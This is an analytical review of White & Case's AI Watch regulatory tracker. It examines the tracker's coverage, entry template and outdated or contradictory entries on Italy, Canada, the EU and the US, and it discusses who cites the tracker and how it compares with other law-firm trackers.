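# AI Watch: Global Regulatory Tracker, a law firm's guide to AI rules by country

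## What AI Watch contains and how an entry is written

*AI Watch: Global Regulatory Tracker* is a free set of web pages on how governments and international bodies regulate artificial intelligence. White & Case, an international commercial law firm, writes it for businesses that operate in many countries. The landing page has an introductory essay and a list of entries, with a summary of one or two sentences beside each name. Each entry is a page on one country, territory or international body. Entries cover laws in force, bills still before a parliament, and government strategies and guidance.

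### Origin and purpose

The tracker dates from spring 2024. No launch announcement has been found, although White & Case issued one for a companion product, its EU AI Act Handbook. The earliest trace is a copy of the firm's publications list from 19 May 2024, which includes the tracker's landing page and 22 entries. The United Nations entry, one of the first, covers a resolution of 21 March 2024, so the firm finished at least that page in the roughly eight weeks between the two dates.

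AI Watch is free, and White & Case's stated reason for publishing it is to inform clients. On its *AI Regulatory* page, which advertises paid advice on AI law, the firm writes that its publications help clients make strategic decisions, and it links to AI Watch under "Highlighted Insights". Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page has the same link below accounts of client deals, including SoftBank's plan to spend up to €75 billion on data centres in France. When Herbert Smith Freehills, another law firm, released a free tracker, one of its directors explained in The Lawyer Mag's *Herbert Smith Freehills releases free global AI tracker* that organisations must follow changes in the law to manage AI risk, a real need that also creates demand for lawyers.

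White & Case entries also appear on JD Supra, a website that republishes law firms' articles and offers the firms "increased visibility" in return. The spring 2024 copy of the EU entry there is labeled "Attorney Advertising". JD Supra is also useful for studying the tracker because it keeps old versions. Its *Latest Publications* page for one contributor has three successive texts of the EU entry, along with entries on the OECD and the G7.

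The tracker therefore both provides a service and advertises the firm. The firm has a good reason to be accurate, since a prospective client may check. It probably has less reason to maintain the pages on places that bring in little work.

### Coverage

In November 2026 the landing page had 34 entries. Six cover international bodies: the African Union, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. The other 28 cover countries and territories. The list had 22 entries in May 2024, and by the middle of that year White & Case had added Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey, bringing it to 27. It has added only seven more since then: the African Union, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

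The firm aims to describe AI rules in "the core markets" where businesses operate, but it gives no criteria for what makes a market core, and the tracker has large gaps. Only five of the EU's 27 member states have an entry (the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). In Latin America, the tracker covers Brazil and Colombia but not Mexico, Chile or Argentina. Singapore is the only South-East Asian country covered, and Russia has no entry.

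The gap in AI Watch's European coverage matters less than it appears from the numbers, because most of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, applies directly in every member state. But each state appoints its own authorities to enforce the Act, so a company that wants to know who will supervise it in Ireland or the Netherlands has to look elsewhere.

The entries vary in length as well as coverage. The firm estimates that those on Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Taiwan each take six minutes to read, while the one on the United States takes 44. The median is ten minutes, and all 34 together take about six and a half hours.

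### The landing page's essay

Above the list, White & Case describes five trends in AI regulation. The first is that "AI" has no common legal definition. The EU's definition is based on the OECD's but differs from it, while Israel and China have no comprehensive definition. Several AI laws apply to companies abroad, so the firm expects international businesses to follow the strictest definition that applies to them.

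The second trend is that legal form varies by country. The EU has a regulation that covers all sectors, the United Kingdom has asked existing regulators to apply five principles, and in the United States most new rules come from the states while the White House pushes for deregulation. The third trend, which overlaps with the second, is a conceptual difference in whether rules are binding or advisory and whether they cover one sector or all. Fourth, many governments have chosen flexible wording, which should outlast changes in technology but leaves companies unsure whether a product will be lawful in a few years. Finally, older laws on copyright, data protection, competition, finance and other areas apply to AI even where no AI law exists.

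All five correctly treat the differences between legal systems as a cost to international business. The essay covers little else, such as whether a given law makes AI safer.

The third trend depends on the distinction between binding law and soft law, which readers need for every entry. Binding law consists of rules that someone can enforce, for instance with a fine or a ban. Soft law consists of strategies, principles and guidelines that governments publish without that backing. *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, uses "soft law" for Japan's non-binding guidelines, which now exist alongside an AI act that avoids direct penalties. Soft law can still change behaviour. In the Japan entry, White & Case remarks that companies there often follow ministry guidelines closely even though they are not binding.

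AI Watch lists binding and non-binding rules under one heading, "Laws/Regulations directly regulating AI", which the firm shortens to "AI Regulations", so the label is no evidence that anyone can enforce a rule. The heading covers the UN resolution of March 2024, which is not binding, and a Council of Europe treaty that, as White & Case reported, its drafters intended as a "global legally binding instrument". In its summary line for the G7, the firm writes that the group's "AI regulations" mandate compliance with human rights law, but in the essay on the same page it writes that G7 principles impose no legal obligations on businesses.

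### The standard headings, with Kazakhstan as the example

A full entry has twelve headings in a fixed order: laws directly regulating AI, their status, other laws affecting AI, the definition of AI, territorial scope, sectoral scope, compliance roles (who has duties), the core issues the rules address, risk categories, key compliance requirements, regulators, and enforcement powers and penalties. This order lets a reader compare two countries on a single topic, such as penalties.

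The template works best where a country has a general AI law, and White & Case's entry on Kazakhstan is a good example. Kazakhstan has two relevant acts. The AI Law, dated 17 November 2025, took effect on 18 January 2026 and sets duties for those who own, run and use AI systems. The Digital Code is a wider statute that treats AI systems as one kind of "digital object". Under the status heading, the firm gives its effective date as 11 July 2026. The same heading covers secondary rules, such as a ministerial order of 1 April 2026 on what counts as an AI system. Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law* gives the same November date for the president's signature of the AI Law, and Morrison Foerster, another law firm, also lists the April order among Kazakh rules.

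The entry then lists six other statutes that touch on AI, from the Civil Code to the 2013 data protection law, and gives the legal definition. Kazakh law defines AI as a "functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans", with results that equal or exceed those of human intellect. Both acts apply within Kazakhstan and to every sector. The AI Law creates three roles. Owners and holders of AI systems have most of the duties, including security, documentation and user support. Users mostly have rights, such as the right to an explanation of an AI decision that affects them. The third role is the operator of a National AI Platform, which builds models and supplies data and AI services.

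Kazakhstan sorts AI systems by risk in two ways. One is the damage that a failure could do:

- Minimal risk: a failure would have minimal impact on users.
- Medium risk: a failure could make users less effective and cause moral harm or material damage.
- High risk: a failure could bring about a social or man-made emergency, or seriously harm defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's livelihoods.

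The owner or holder of the system does the classifying. The other scale measures how far the system acts without people:

- Low autonomy: the system processes data and makes recommendations, and a human takes every final decision.
- Medium autonomy: the system decides, and a human can still correct or cancel the decision.
- High autonomy: no human can correct or cancel the decision. Separate laws are to set the rules for such systems.

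The longest part of the entry covers compliance requirements. Owners must reassess risks at least once a year. Anyone who distributes synthetic content must label it in machine-readable form and add a warning that people can perceive. Developers may train models on copyrighted works unless the rights-holder has posted a machine-readable prohibition. The main regulator is the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. The entry has 44 footnotes, and most of these statements have one that cites a numbered article, so a reader with access to the statutes can check them.

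The firm describes two offences under penalties: failing to inform users about synthetic output that may mislead them, and failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system when this results in certain kinds of harm. The fines are multiples of an official unit worth 4,325 tenge in 2026. The dollar figures are the firm's approximations.

| | Individuals | Small businesses and non-profits | Medium-sized businesses | Large businesses |
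|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offence | 15 units ($130) | 20 units ($173) | 30 units ($260) | 100 units ($865) |
| Repeat within a year | 30 units ($260) | 50 units ($433) | 70 units ($606) | 200 units ($1,730) |

A repeat offence can also lead to the suspension or prohibition of the AI system, which is surely the sanction a large company would fear most. Under the same heading in the EU entry, White & Case gives a top fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The template makes such comparisons easy. The firm cites the article of the offences code that contains the fines but omits the act that put them there, Law No. 232-VIII, which Morrison Foerster lists.

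### Entries for countries without a general AI law

The template fits the United States poorly because the country has no general federal statute on AI. In the December 2026 copy, White & Case begins the text under six headings (territorial scope, sectoral scope, compliance roles, core issues, risk categories and penalties) by repeating, in some form, that there is no comprehensive federal legislation. The heading for key compliance requirements is missing.

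Congress has passed one AI-specific law, on intimate images published without consent, but the states have passed a great many. The firm describes the state laws under the status heading and groups them by subject, such as automated decisions, transparency, chatbots and pricing algorithms. It notes there, for example, that California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue reaches $500 million. Under "Compliance roles", the firm says only that developers have no specific federal obligations. The headings are therefore a poor guide to the US rules, and the long section on the states is the part to read.

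India has no general AI law either, and White & Case repeats this under nine of the twelve headings. But here the firm usually goes on to describe the closest rules that do apply, which makes the entry much easier to use despite the repetition. For example, under key compliance requirements, it explains that a February 2026 amendment to India's internet rules requires online intermediaries to label synthetic audio and video and embed permanent metadata in it.

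For Canada, White & Case instead filled the headings from a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The entry, which has a 2024 copyright line, uses the same layout as one for a law in force. It describes the bill's seven classes of "high-impact" system, its proposed commissioner and its fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of global revenue, largely in the present tense. The firm notes under the status heading that the bill was still in committee and might lapse at the next election, which is why status is the heading to read first in any entry, before relying on a duty or fine listed further down.

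### Authors and disclaimer

The landing page lists four partners as contacts, in London, Los Angeles, New York and Berlin. White & Case credits more junior people with work on its own entries. The first version of the EU entry names two trainee solicitors, who were still training to qualify. By mid-2024 the firm had added a legal intern in Berlin to the credits. A 2025 version names the intern again, a new trainee, and one of the original trainees, by then an associate. The US entry credits a staff attorney and an associate, both in Los Angeles. The entries on Kazakhstan, India and Japan name no contributors.

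The Canada entry is the exception, because its contributors come from an outside firm, McCarthy Tétrault, and two of the three are partners. It has the most senior contributors but is also the entry that rests on an unpassed bill, so seniority is a poor guide to an entry's reliability. Junior authorship is common in law-firm publishing, and the footnotes partly offset it, but White & Case does not state on the entries which partner, if any, reviewed the text.

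White & Case ends each entry with a disclaimer that the text is general information, "is not, and does not attempt to be, comprehensive in nature", and should not be regarded as legal advice. The JD Supra copy carries a blunter notice that nobody should act on the information without legal advice on their own situation.

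## What dated copies show about updates and errors

White & Case says on the landing page that AI Watch "is updated on a regular basis", but doesn't say how often. The only date that applies to a whole entry is the copyright year at the bottom, so a reader cannot tell whether the firm last revised the text a week ago or eleven months ago. In September 2025, the firm promised less, saying that the tracker "will develop over time", with updates and new jurisdictions "when appropriate".

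### How to date an entry

The landing page has no change log, so the best way to learn how the firm maintains the tracker is to compare copies of the same page from different dates and check each one against the law.

The text of a stored copy can be older than its storage date. A copy of the Italy entry stored in February 2026 contains the statement that Italy "is not expected to enact" a general AI law, although Italy had enacted one about five months earlier. But the copyright year on that copy is 2024, and the list of entries at the top lacks Hong Kong and Colombia, both of which were on the landing page by September 2025. The text is therefore old, and it would be unfair to treat it as White & Case's view in 2026.

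The text itself gives better clues to when an entry was written. The firm can't have finished an entry before the latest event it reports, and usually finished it before any deadline it treats as still ahead. The list of entries also helps, since the firm prints it at the top of every page.

The entries on Italy, Canada, the European Union and the United States have enough surviving versions or internal dates to study this way. AI law changed a lot in all four places between 2024 and 2026, so these entries had more chances to fall behind than an entry on a country where little happened. They can show how errors arise, and one outdated entry is enough to prove that regular updating does not reach every page, but the sample is too small and too far from random to give an error rate for all 34 entries.

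### The landing page in September 2025 and November 2026

The two copies of the landing page are fourteen months apart. In that time the firm added Kazakhstan and rewrote the summary lines for South Korea and the United Nations. The South Korean line used to describe an AI act awaiting approval by the National Assembly and now describes one that "has been promulgated". The other 31 lines are identical.

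An unchanged line can still be true, and many are. The African Union's continental strategy, for example, is still its main policy on AI. But at least six lines were out of date by November 2026:

| Entry | Summary line in November 2026 | Position by then |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is "expected to regulate AI at the federal level" | The bill died in January 2025 |
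| Council of Europe | The Council "is developing a new Convention on AI" | Ten signatories signed the convention on 5 September 2024 |
| Italy | Italy "engages in political discussions for future laws" | Italy's AI law took effect on 10 October 2025 |
| Spain | Spain "actively participates in EU AI Act negotiations" | The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 |
| Switzerland | Switzerland "aims to finalize an AI regulatory proposal in 2025" | The target year had passed |
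| United States | The US "aims to introduce AI legislation and a federal regulation authority" | In March 2026 the White House advised Congress against a new AI regulator |

The lines on Spain and the Council of Europe were already a year out of date in September 2025. White & Case had the right facts at the time, since its EU entry from that month gives the date the Act entered into force and names the convention's ten signatories.

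The US line suggests how such mismatches arise. In late 2024, White & Case opened the US entry with the sentence that is still on the landing page. The firm has since rewritten the entry's opening but left the landing page unchanged. An outdated summary line is therefore weak evidence about the entry behind it, and the entries for Italy and the United States are far better than their summary lines. The Canadian line also has a slip that any rereading should have caught. It ends with "provincial legislatures have yet to be introduced", where the firm must have meant provincial legislation.

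White & Case did revise the essay above the list. The new text mentions the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, so White & Case probably finished the revision between then and mid-November. White & Case also added the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system, gave the states more weight in the passage on the US, and moved the United Kingdom and Japan from the group of countries without a comprehensive definition of AI to the group that has proposed one.

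The revision was substantial but careless in places. The published text has numbers in brackets after the words "China" and "US", which look like leftovers from a draft. The firm also reworded its sentence on Canada's proposed definition of AI without mentioning that the bill containing the definition had lapsed.

### Italy

White & Case has rewritten the Italy entry twice, and the result is mostly good. In the 2024 version, the firm expected the EU AI Act to be Italy's only general AI law. A 2025 version described a bill. The third version, marked "(UPDATED)" in its JD Supra title, covers Law 132/2025, which made Italy the first EU member state with a comprehensive national AI framework.

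White & Case must have finished this version after the law took effect on 10 October 2025. The firm probably finished it before the end of February 2026, since it still expects guidelines from the health ministry by that month. That would mean it replaced the entry less than five months after the law took effect.

The new text has one clear mistake, which is that it says Italy adopted the law on 10 October. White & Case's own first footnote dates the law 23 September, and Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, gives 23 September for adoption and 10 October for entry into force. The mistake does little harm, because the date the law began to apply matters most to companies, and White & Case gives that date correctly under the status heading.

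A difference over medical research could matter more. White & Case writes that public and non-profit bodies may process personal data to develop AI for health care if they give general notice and anonymise the data. Norton Rose Fulbright writes that the law permits the secondary use of *pseudonymised* data, which someone could still link to a person by using other information. EU data protection law applies to pseudonymised data but not to anonymous data, so a hospital planning such a project should check the statute.

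The two firms agree on other points. Both report a new offence of spreading harmful deepfakes, with one to five years in prison, and longer sentences for crimes committed with AI. Both also report that employers must tell workers when they use AI, that doctors keep responsibility for medical decisions, and that the government has twelve months to issue further decrees. White & Case gives the deadline for those decrees as 10 October 2026. That date has passed, so readers of this version need to check elsewhere whether the government met it.

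The firm kept some of the 2024 text in the new version, including a passage on Italy's "National AI Strategy (2022-2024)". The years are still in a footnote, but the firm removed them from the sentence, so a strategy whose period is over reads like a current one.

### Canada

The Canada entry is the worst of the four. In a copy stored on 30 May 2026, White & Case still treats the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as pending. The latest event in the text is the launch of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on 12 November 2024. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the prorogation of Parliament, ending its session. Prorogation "entirely terminated" the bills that had not received royal assent, according to the Canadian law firm Fasken (2025). Hung, Li and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Canada's High-Stakes AI Gamble* that the AI bill was one of them.

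The entry was therefore up to date for less than eight weeks. The firm had warned that the bill might lapse at the 2025 election, but it did not last that long.

The storage date again proves little by itself. This copy's list of entries lacks Colombia, so the page is older than the September 2025 landing page, and JD Supra had the same text by February 2025. But no later version has turned up, and some evidence suggests that none exists. The November 2026 landing page has the old summary line for Canada and the same estimated reading time as the old copy, 15 minutes. For Italy, where the firm did rewrite the entry, the estimate rose from six minutes to nine. One possible reason for the apparent lack of an update is that it may require work from the entry's outside contributors.

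The error matters in practice because Canada has changed its approach. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), the government signalled in its new national AI strategy that it would address AI risks through targeted legislation. On 15 June 2026, the minister responsible for AI introduced a bill to replace the federal privacy law for businesses. A company that relied on AI Watch would instead be preparing for accountability frameworks and fines from a bill that had died.

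The entry was also incomplete when the firm published it. White & Case writes that provincial legislatures "have yet to introduce laws to directly regulate AI", but Hung and colleagues describe two Ontario statutes from 2024. One requires public bodies that use AI to disclose that use, manage the risks and provide for human oversight. From January 2026, the other requires employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen or assess applicants. White & Case's sentence is defensible only if it refers to general AI laws, and an Ontario employer would not read it that way.

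### The European Union

White & Case updated the EU entry much sooner after events. In the copy stored on 13 September 2025, the firm reports that the European Commission published the final code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July, and describes a decision on the code as planned for 2 August, so it must have written this passage within about three weeks of the code's publication. The passage summarises the code's three chapters, on transparency, safety and copyright, and links each to the articles of the EU AI Act that it supports.

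But the firm added this material without removing the outdated text. The entry still lists the final version as "scheduled to be published in May 2025" a few paragraphs above the news of the final code.

A more serious case is the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. Under the first heading, White & Case correctly reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because there was no consensus on core issues. Under the last heading, on enforcement and penalties, the firm describes the same directive in the present tense, as though it were law. It writes that the directive "increases the claimants’ likelihood of a successful claim" by letting courts presume that a breach of duty caused the damage, and that it "gives national courts the power to order disclosure of evidence". The standard headings make it easy to go straight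 to penalties, and a reader who did so would wrongly believe that claimants have these rights.

The entry is wrong in the opposite way about the Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation from makers of defective software. White & Case describes what the directive will do "if adopted", but the EU had already adopted it in October 2024.

Neither error affects the account of the EU AI Act, which is the reason most readers come to the page. The firm cites an article or recital of the Act for almost every statement in that account. The larger risk is that the copy is out of date. Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus has since extended the deadlines for high-risk systems and added new prohibited practices, so the dates in the 2025 copy are unreliable for planning. The firm knew of the change early, since White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*,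 an article separate from the tracker, covered the provisional agreement before the EU formally adopted it. In November 2026 the landing page lists a reading time of 16 minutes for the EU entry, the same as in the September 2025 copy. This may mean that the firm has added little to the entry, although a rewritten text could happen to be the same length.

### The United States

The US entry is, up to a point, the most current of the four. The copy stored on 5 December 2026 covers a White House legislative framework of 20 March, a federal privacy bill of 21 April, a Colorado statute of 14 May, a Connecticut statute of 27 May and an executive order of 2 June. White & Case probably finished the text in early June, since the text describes two Washington State laws that took effect on 11 June as still to come. The entry is well maintained, as it included the Connecticut statute within about two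 weeks of enactment.

The entry covers nothing after 2 June. The most important omission is Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster reported that month, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028. White & Case discusses other Illinois laws in the entry, on employment discrimination and biometric data, so SB 315 is missing because the entry is out of date. The copy also includes the revised essay, which mentions the Digital Omnibus. Someone at the firm therefore seems to have edited the tracker in late July or later without updating the US text.

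The entry is probably wrong about who must comply with New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced models. White & Case writes that the act covers developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing to train a model and more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A young laboratory with high training costs and little revenue would be covered under the first test but not the second.

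White & Case also lists a duty to hire a third party for an independent audit. This is hard to reconcile with Morrison Foerster's description of the Illinois law as the first to require annual audits. White & Case probably summarised the act as it stood before New York amended it, though the effective date it gives, 1 January 2027, is correct. A developer should take the thresholds and any audit duty from the amended statute.

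The passage on Colorado shows how the firm builds up an entry over time. In the late 2024 version, White & Case described the Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, and ended with a sentence on when it would take effect. In the 2026 copy, almost all of that description is still there, in the present tense, including the statement that developers and deployers "must use reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. The firm then adds, in order:

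- an AI company's lawsuit against the act
- the Justice Department's intervention on the company's side
- a federal judge's approval of a delay in enforcement
- Colorado's repeal of the act on 14 May 2026 and its replacement by SB 189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027

White & Case mentions the repeal and only then explains that SB 189 removes the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. This is all in one paragraph, so someone who stops halfway will have learned about a duty that Colorado has abolished, although the overview at the top of the entry mentions the replacement.

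The same habit explains smaller inconsistencies. White & Case reports that the Trump administration "is considering" an order on the vetting of new AI models and that it is unclear whether the president will issue it. A few paragraphs later, the firm describes the order of 2 June, which appears to be the result. One bullet point, written in late 2024 and still there two years later, calls a California law on brain data "recently enacted" but also explains what it would do "if signed into law".

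The contradiction over the AI Liability Directive in the EU entry probably arose the same way, when an editor added the directive's withdrawal under one heading without checking for mentions of it under the others. When two statements in an entry conflict, the one with the later date is usually more reliable.

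## Who cites AI Watch and for what

How much an outdated entry matters depends on who relies on it, and there are few written records of that. The known citations are in an open casebook, a university library guide and a book chapter on auditing AI. The casebook and the library guide point readers to AI Watch for further material. The chapter cites two entries to support specific statements of law.

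AI Watch could also be cited to support the general claim that AI rules differ between countries, though no work found so far cites it for this alone. On the landing page, White & Case warns that international businesses may face "substantially different" compliance challenges in different parts of the world.

### Teaching

*AI and the Law* (2024) is a free online textbook for lawyers and compliance officers on H2O, a platform for openly licensed casebooks (collections of class readings for law students). The book covers a new topic each week, and over a semester students write an AI compliance plan for a future company.

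A casebook on H2O assigns White & Case's EU entry as one of its readings. In a note, the editor describes the entry as a summary of the EU AI Act "from a compliance point of view" and adds that the list of compliance concerns "will be helpful to you later", presumably when students write their plans. A second version of the casebook on H2O has the same note, so the two count as one use.

According to H2O's *Change history*, the editor added the entry on 18 January 2025, along with eight other items. Several of those concern places or bodies that AI Watch also covers. For China, the editor chose an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The editor chose the organisations' own texts for the OECD and the United Nations, and a voluntary code of conduct for Canada. The Canadian choice was fortunate, because the bill at the centre of White & Case's Canada entry had died twelve days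 earlier. The editor therefore used AI Watch as a good summary of one long statute and made little use of it as a tracker.

The EU entry was mostly current on that day. The European Commission did not withdraw the AI Liability Directive until the following month, and a copy stored on JD Supra in April 2025 shows that White & Case had added the withdrawal by then. The January entry almost certainly already contained the mistake about the Product Liability Directive, but the editor's note directs students to the duties in the EU AI Act, which the entry described correctly.

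A teacher who links to a live page can't know what it will say a year later. This editor revises the book often, and in February 2026 removed a Dentons article on "AI trends for 2025" and a collection of predictions for the same year. Titles like these make it obvious when a reading is old, but AI Watch has no year in its title, so nothing on the reading list would prompt a teacher to check it again.

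It is unclear whether students still read the entry. The change history, which runs to 28 February 2026, does not list the entry as removed. But on 29 December 2025 the editor removed something called "AI Regulation Internationally", which may have been the section that contained it.

### Libraries

HSU Library's *AI Governance* is a guide for students and researchers at the Hang Seng University of Hong Kong. In the September 2025 version, the librarians summarise AI rules in China, the EU and the United States, and refer readers to other sources for other countries. Their alphabetical list of highlighted resources starts with AI Watch and includes a House of Lords Library article on AI, Stanford University's AI Index and a page of AI news from another law firm, Sidley Austin.

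In their description of AI Watch, the librarians name seven of the jurisdictions it covers, five of them in Asia. They leave out Hong Kong, although AI Watch had an entry for it by that month. They probably wrote the description earlier and did not update it.

The librarians' own summary of US law shows why a library might prefer to link to a tracker. It presents President Biden's October 2023 order on AI as though it were still in force, although President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. Librarians who cover every subject at a university can hardly follow AI law week by week. AI Watch also has to meet only a low standard to be linked in this way, since the librarians do not vouch for any particular statement in it. Their guide is for a whole university, and no law library guide that lists AI Watch has been found.

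### Research

Accuracy matters more when a researcher cites an entry as evidence of what the law is. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a chapter that Cambridge University Press has accepted for publication, is about whether outsiders can check an AI system against legal, ethical and technical standards. To show that the EU is not alone in requiring such checks, it describes rules in China and Australia and cites the AI Watch entry for each.

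The chapter is mainly about the EU, for which it cites articles of the EU AI Act directly. Its authors work in the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland, and they seem to have turned to White & Case for legal systems further from their own. This is a sensible way to use a tracker, but it makes them less likely to notice a mistake in it.

#### China

The China citation supports two statements. The first is that China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and set up centralised rules focused on national security. The paper also cites a journal article for this, and HSU Library gives the same date.

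The second statement is that providers must label AI-generated content in two ways, with an explicit label that users can perceive and an implicit one in the file's metadata. The chapter cites only White & Case for this. The duty is real, but the chapter presents it as part of the 2023 measures, while the description closely matches a separate set of labelling rules that HSU Library dates to 1 September 2025. Verma and colleagues date the China entry to 29 May 2025, three months before those rules took effect. The rules were in force by the time the chapter appeared in September, but a reader who wanted the details would probably look in the wrong law. It is unclear whether the two sets of rules were first confused in AI Watch or in the chapter.

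#### Australia

The authors cite the Australia entry, which they date to 16 December 2024, for the government's proposed mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and the country's voluntary ethics principles for all AI systems. The entry was nine months old when the chapter appeared, but Australia had still not enacted the guardrails, so the authors were correct to write that these "may become legally binding". They also cite the Australian government and one other work, so the passage does not rely on White & Case alone.

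The two full dates are odd, since stored entries have only a copyright year. The authors may have taken them from the firm's website or given the days they read the pages. Anyone who cites an entry should record the date they read it and save a copy, since the firm can replace the text at any time.

#### The entry that the authors did not cite

The chapter's clearest legal mistake concerns the United States, where it does not use AI Watch. It describes the Algorithmic Accountability Act as "enacted during President Biden's term", but Congress never passed it, and the chapter's own reference leads to the text of a 2023 Senate bill. White & Case begins the US entry, a copy of which was on JD Supra by June 2025, by stating that there is no comprehensive federal legislation on AI and that Congress is considering more than 120 AI bills. Citing the primary source, as the chapter does, is normally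 good practice, but the text of a bill looks much like the text of a law, and AI Watch entries have a status heading to prevent this confusion.

#### Other law firms as sources

Researchers cite other law firms' pages in the same way. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a comparison of AI rules across jurisdictions, cites a page on California's AI laws from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and a June 2025 survey of state laws from the Beckage Firm. Its sources for the Asia-Pacific region include a company blog post, though for South Korea's AI act it cites a press release from the responsible ministry. Free summaries are easy to find, and an author who needs one sentence on a foreign law may use the first one that comes up.

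No other research citing AI Watch has turned up, but there may well be some, because search engines seldom show a paper's reference list and misprints can hide citations. For example, Verma and colleagues cite the Australia entry as "White & Chase" in their text, though they spell the name correctly, as "White & Case", in their reference list.

### Practising lawyers, public bodies and the press

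White & Case writes AI Watch for businesses and their lawyers, but none of the citations found so far come from a practising lawyer or a compliance department. The closest is in the H2O casebook, which is used to train people for legal and compliance work.

Citations are weak evidence of how many lawyers read the tracker, because lawyers seldom cite the source they consult first. Someone who starts from an AI Watch entry can follow its footnotes to the statute, and will then cite the statute in any advice to a client. That advice is usually confidential, as are companies' internal compliance papers. An entry could therefore have thousands of regular readers and no citations. A cited entry may also go unread, since a link in a library guide doesn't prove that any student has clicked on it.

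Rival law firms publish lists of useful sources, but they have an obvious reason to leave White & Case out. Winston & Strawn's *Links to External AI Resources* lists trackers from Duke University, the Brennan Center for Justice (a policy institute) and the US Chamber of Commerce, none of which competes with the firm for legal work.

A brief search also found no parliamentary or government report that cites AI Watch. Public bodies often have better sources of their own. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, records what parliaments have done about AI. Its record includes committee reports, such as one from February 2025 that called for a parliamentary oversight committee on AI, and small measures, such as Austria's law of January 2024, which set up an AI Service Centre to analyse regulation and advise public and private institutions. AI Watch has no entry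 on Austria, and White & Case writes about what companies must do, which is less useful to a parliament that wants to know how other parliaments work.

Two news searches found no article that names AI Watch. Trade publications have reported on similar products from other firms. Weld (2024), in *Akin Debuts AI Law & Regulation Info Tracker*, covered the launch of the law firm Akin's tracker for Law360, a legal news service, on 2 August 2024, and The Lawyer Mag covered the launch of Herbert Smith Freehills's tracker. Both articles report a launch rather than rely on a tracker for a point of law. White & Case does not seem to have announced a launch for AI Watch, so reporters had no obvious occasion to write about it. The searches could easily have missed an article that mentions AI Watch in passing as a source on a point of law, particularly one behind a paywall.

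### How entries reach readers

Readers can find AI Watch without following a citation, because White & Case promotes the tracker on its AI practice pages and lists each entry as a separate publication. In the firm's May 2024 list, the entries on India, the G7, Brazil and Australia have their own titles and summary lines, so a reader interested in Brazil can open that entry without going through the landing page.

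The list may also help readers tell when an entry has changed. In a copy from May 2025, the Kenya entry appears beside recent items, including an alert about a new executive order on deep-sea mining. The Kenya entry was then about a year old, so White & Case had probably revised it and moved it back up the list. If the firm usually does this, an entry's position gives a rough date for its last revision. This practice might also explain the full dates in Verma and colleagues' references.

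The second channel is email, which White & Case offers through a subscription to "AI-related updates" on the landing page. The firm does not promise to tell subscribers when it changes an entry. Subscribers may hear about a new law before the tracker covers it, because White & Case also publishes separate articles on legal developments, as it did with the Digital Omnibus. No figures for subscribers or page views were found.

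JD Supra reaches people who may never visit the firm's website. They can browse by topic or sign up for a free morning email on the authors and subjects they choose. On some narrow topic pages, such as the one that combines "Doing Business" with "Machine Learning", the AI Watch landing page is the only result.

Old versions of entries remain on JD Supra after the law has changed. The June 2025 copy of the US entry still lists Biden's order among the existing federal frameworks, about five months after Trump revoked it. Not every copy is so outdated, and the April 2025 copy of the EU entry was much more current. It is safer to check the version on White & Case's own site before using an entry found on JD Supra.

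## How AI Watch compares with other trackers

Readers can check an AI Watch entry against several other trackers. Other law firms publish free guides to AI law, a professional association keeps a tracker for its members, and public and non-profit bodies run databases of AI policies.

### Other law firms' guides

Bird & Bird's *AI Regulatory Horizon Tracker*, which covers 22 jurisdictions, is the closest to AI Watch in form. Its colour-coded table separates places with binding rules from those with only guidance or discussion. Each country page covers the same questions, such as whether an AI law is in force and who supervises it.

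CMS, another international law firm, advertises "over 40 jurisdictions" in its *AI Regulation Scanner* and gives at-a-glance risk ratings. The menu on its *AI laws and regulation in Italy* page lists 39, including 17 EU member states, compared with five in AI Watch. CMS also covers Mexico and Chile but has no page on the United States, Canada, Japan or South Korea. The two guides therefore fill many of each other's gaps, though neither covers Ireland.

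HSF Kramer, formerly Herbert Smith Freehills, arranges its pages by legal field and gives more space to enforcement than AI Watch does. Its Italy page has one paragraph on the national AI law, but it also covers the privacy regulator's €15 million fine on OpenAI in November 2024 and a Rome court's annulment of that fine in March 2026. White & Case's Italy entry in AI Watch does not mention the case.

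Orrick, a US law firm, covers only American states. Its *AI Law Center* (2025) counts more than 160 state AI laws, and its *U.S. AI Law Tracker* gives each one a row with a link, effective date, main requirements and penalties.

Of these firms, Bird & Bird dates its text most precisely. Its *Italy* page ends with a note that the information is accurate up to 15 October 2025. However, the firm incorrectly answers "N/A" to the question of whether intellectual property law addresses AI. Italy's new AI law, in force since 10 October, has rules on copyright.

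### The privacy profession's tracker

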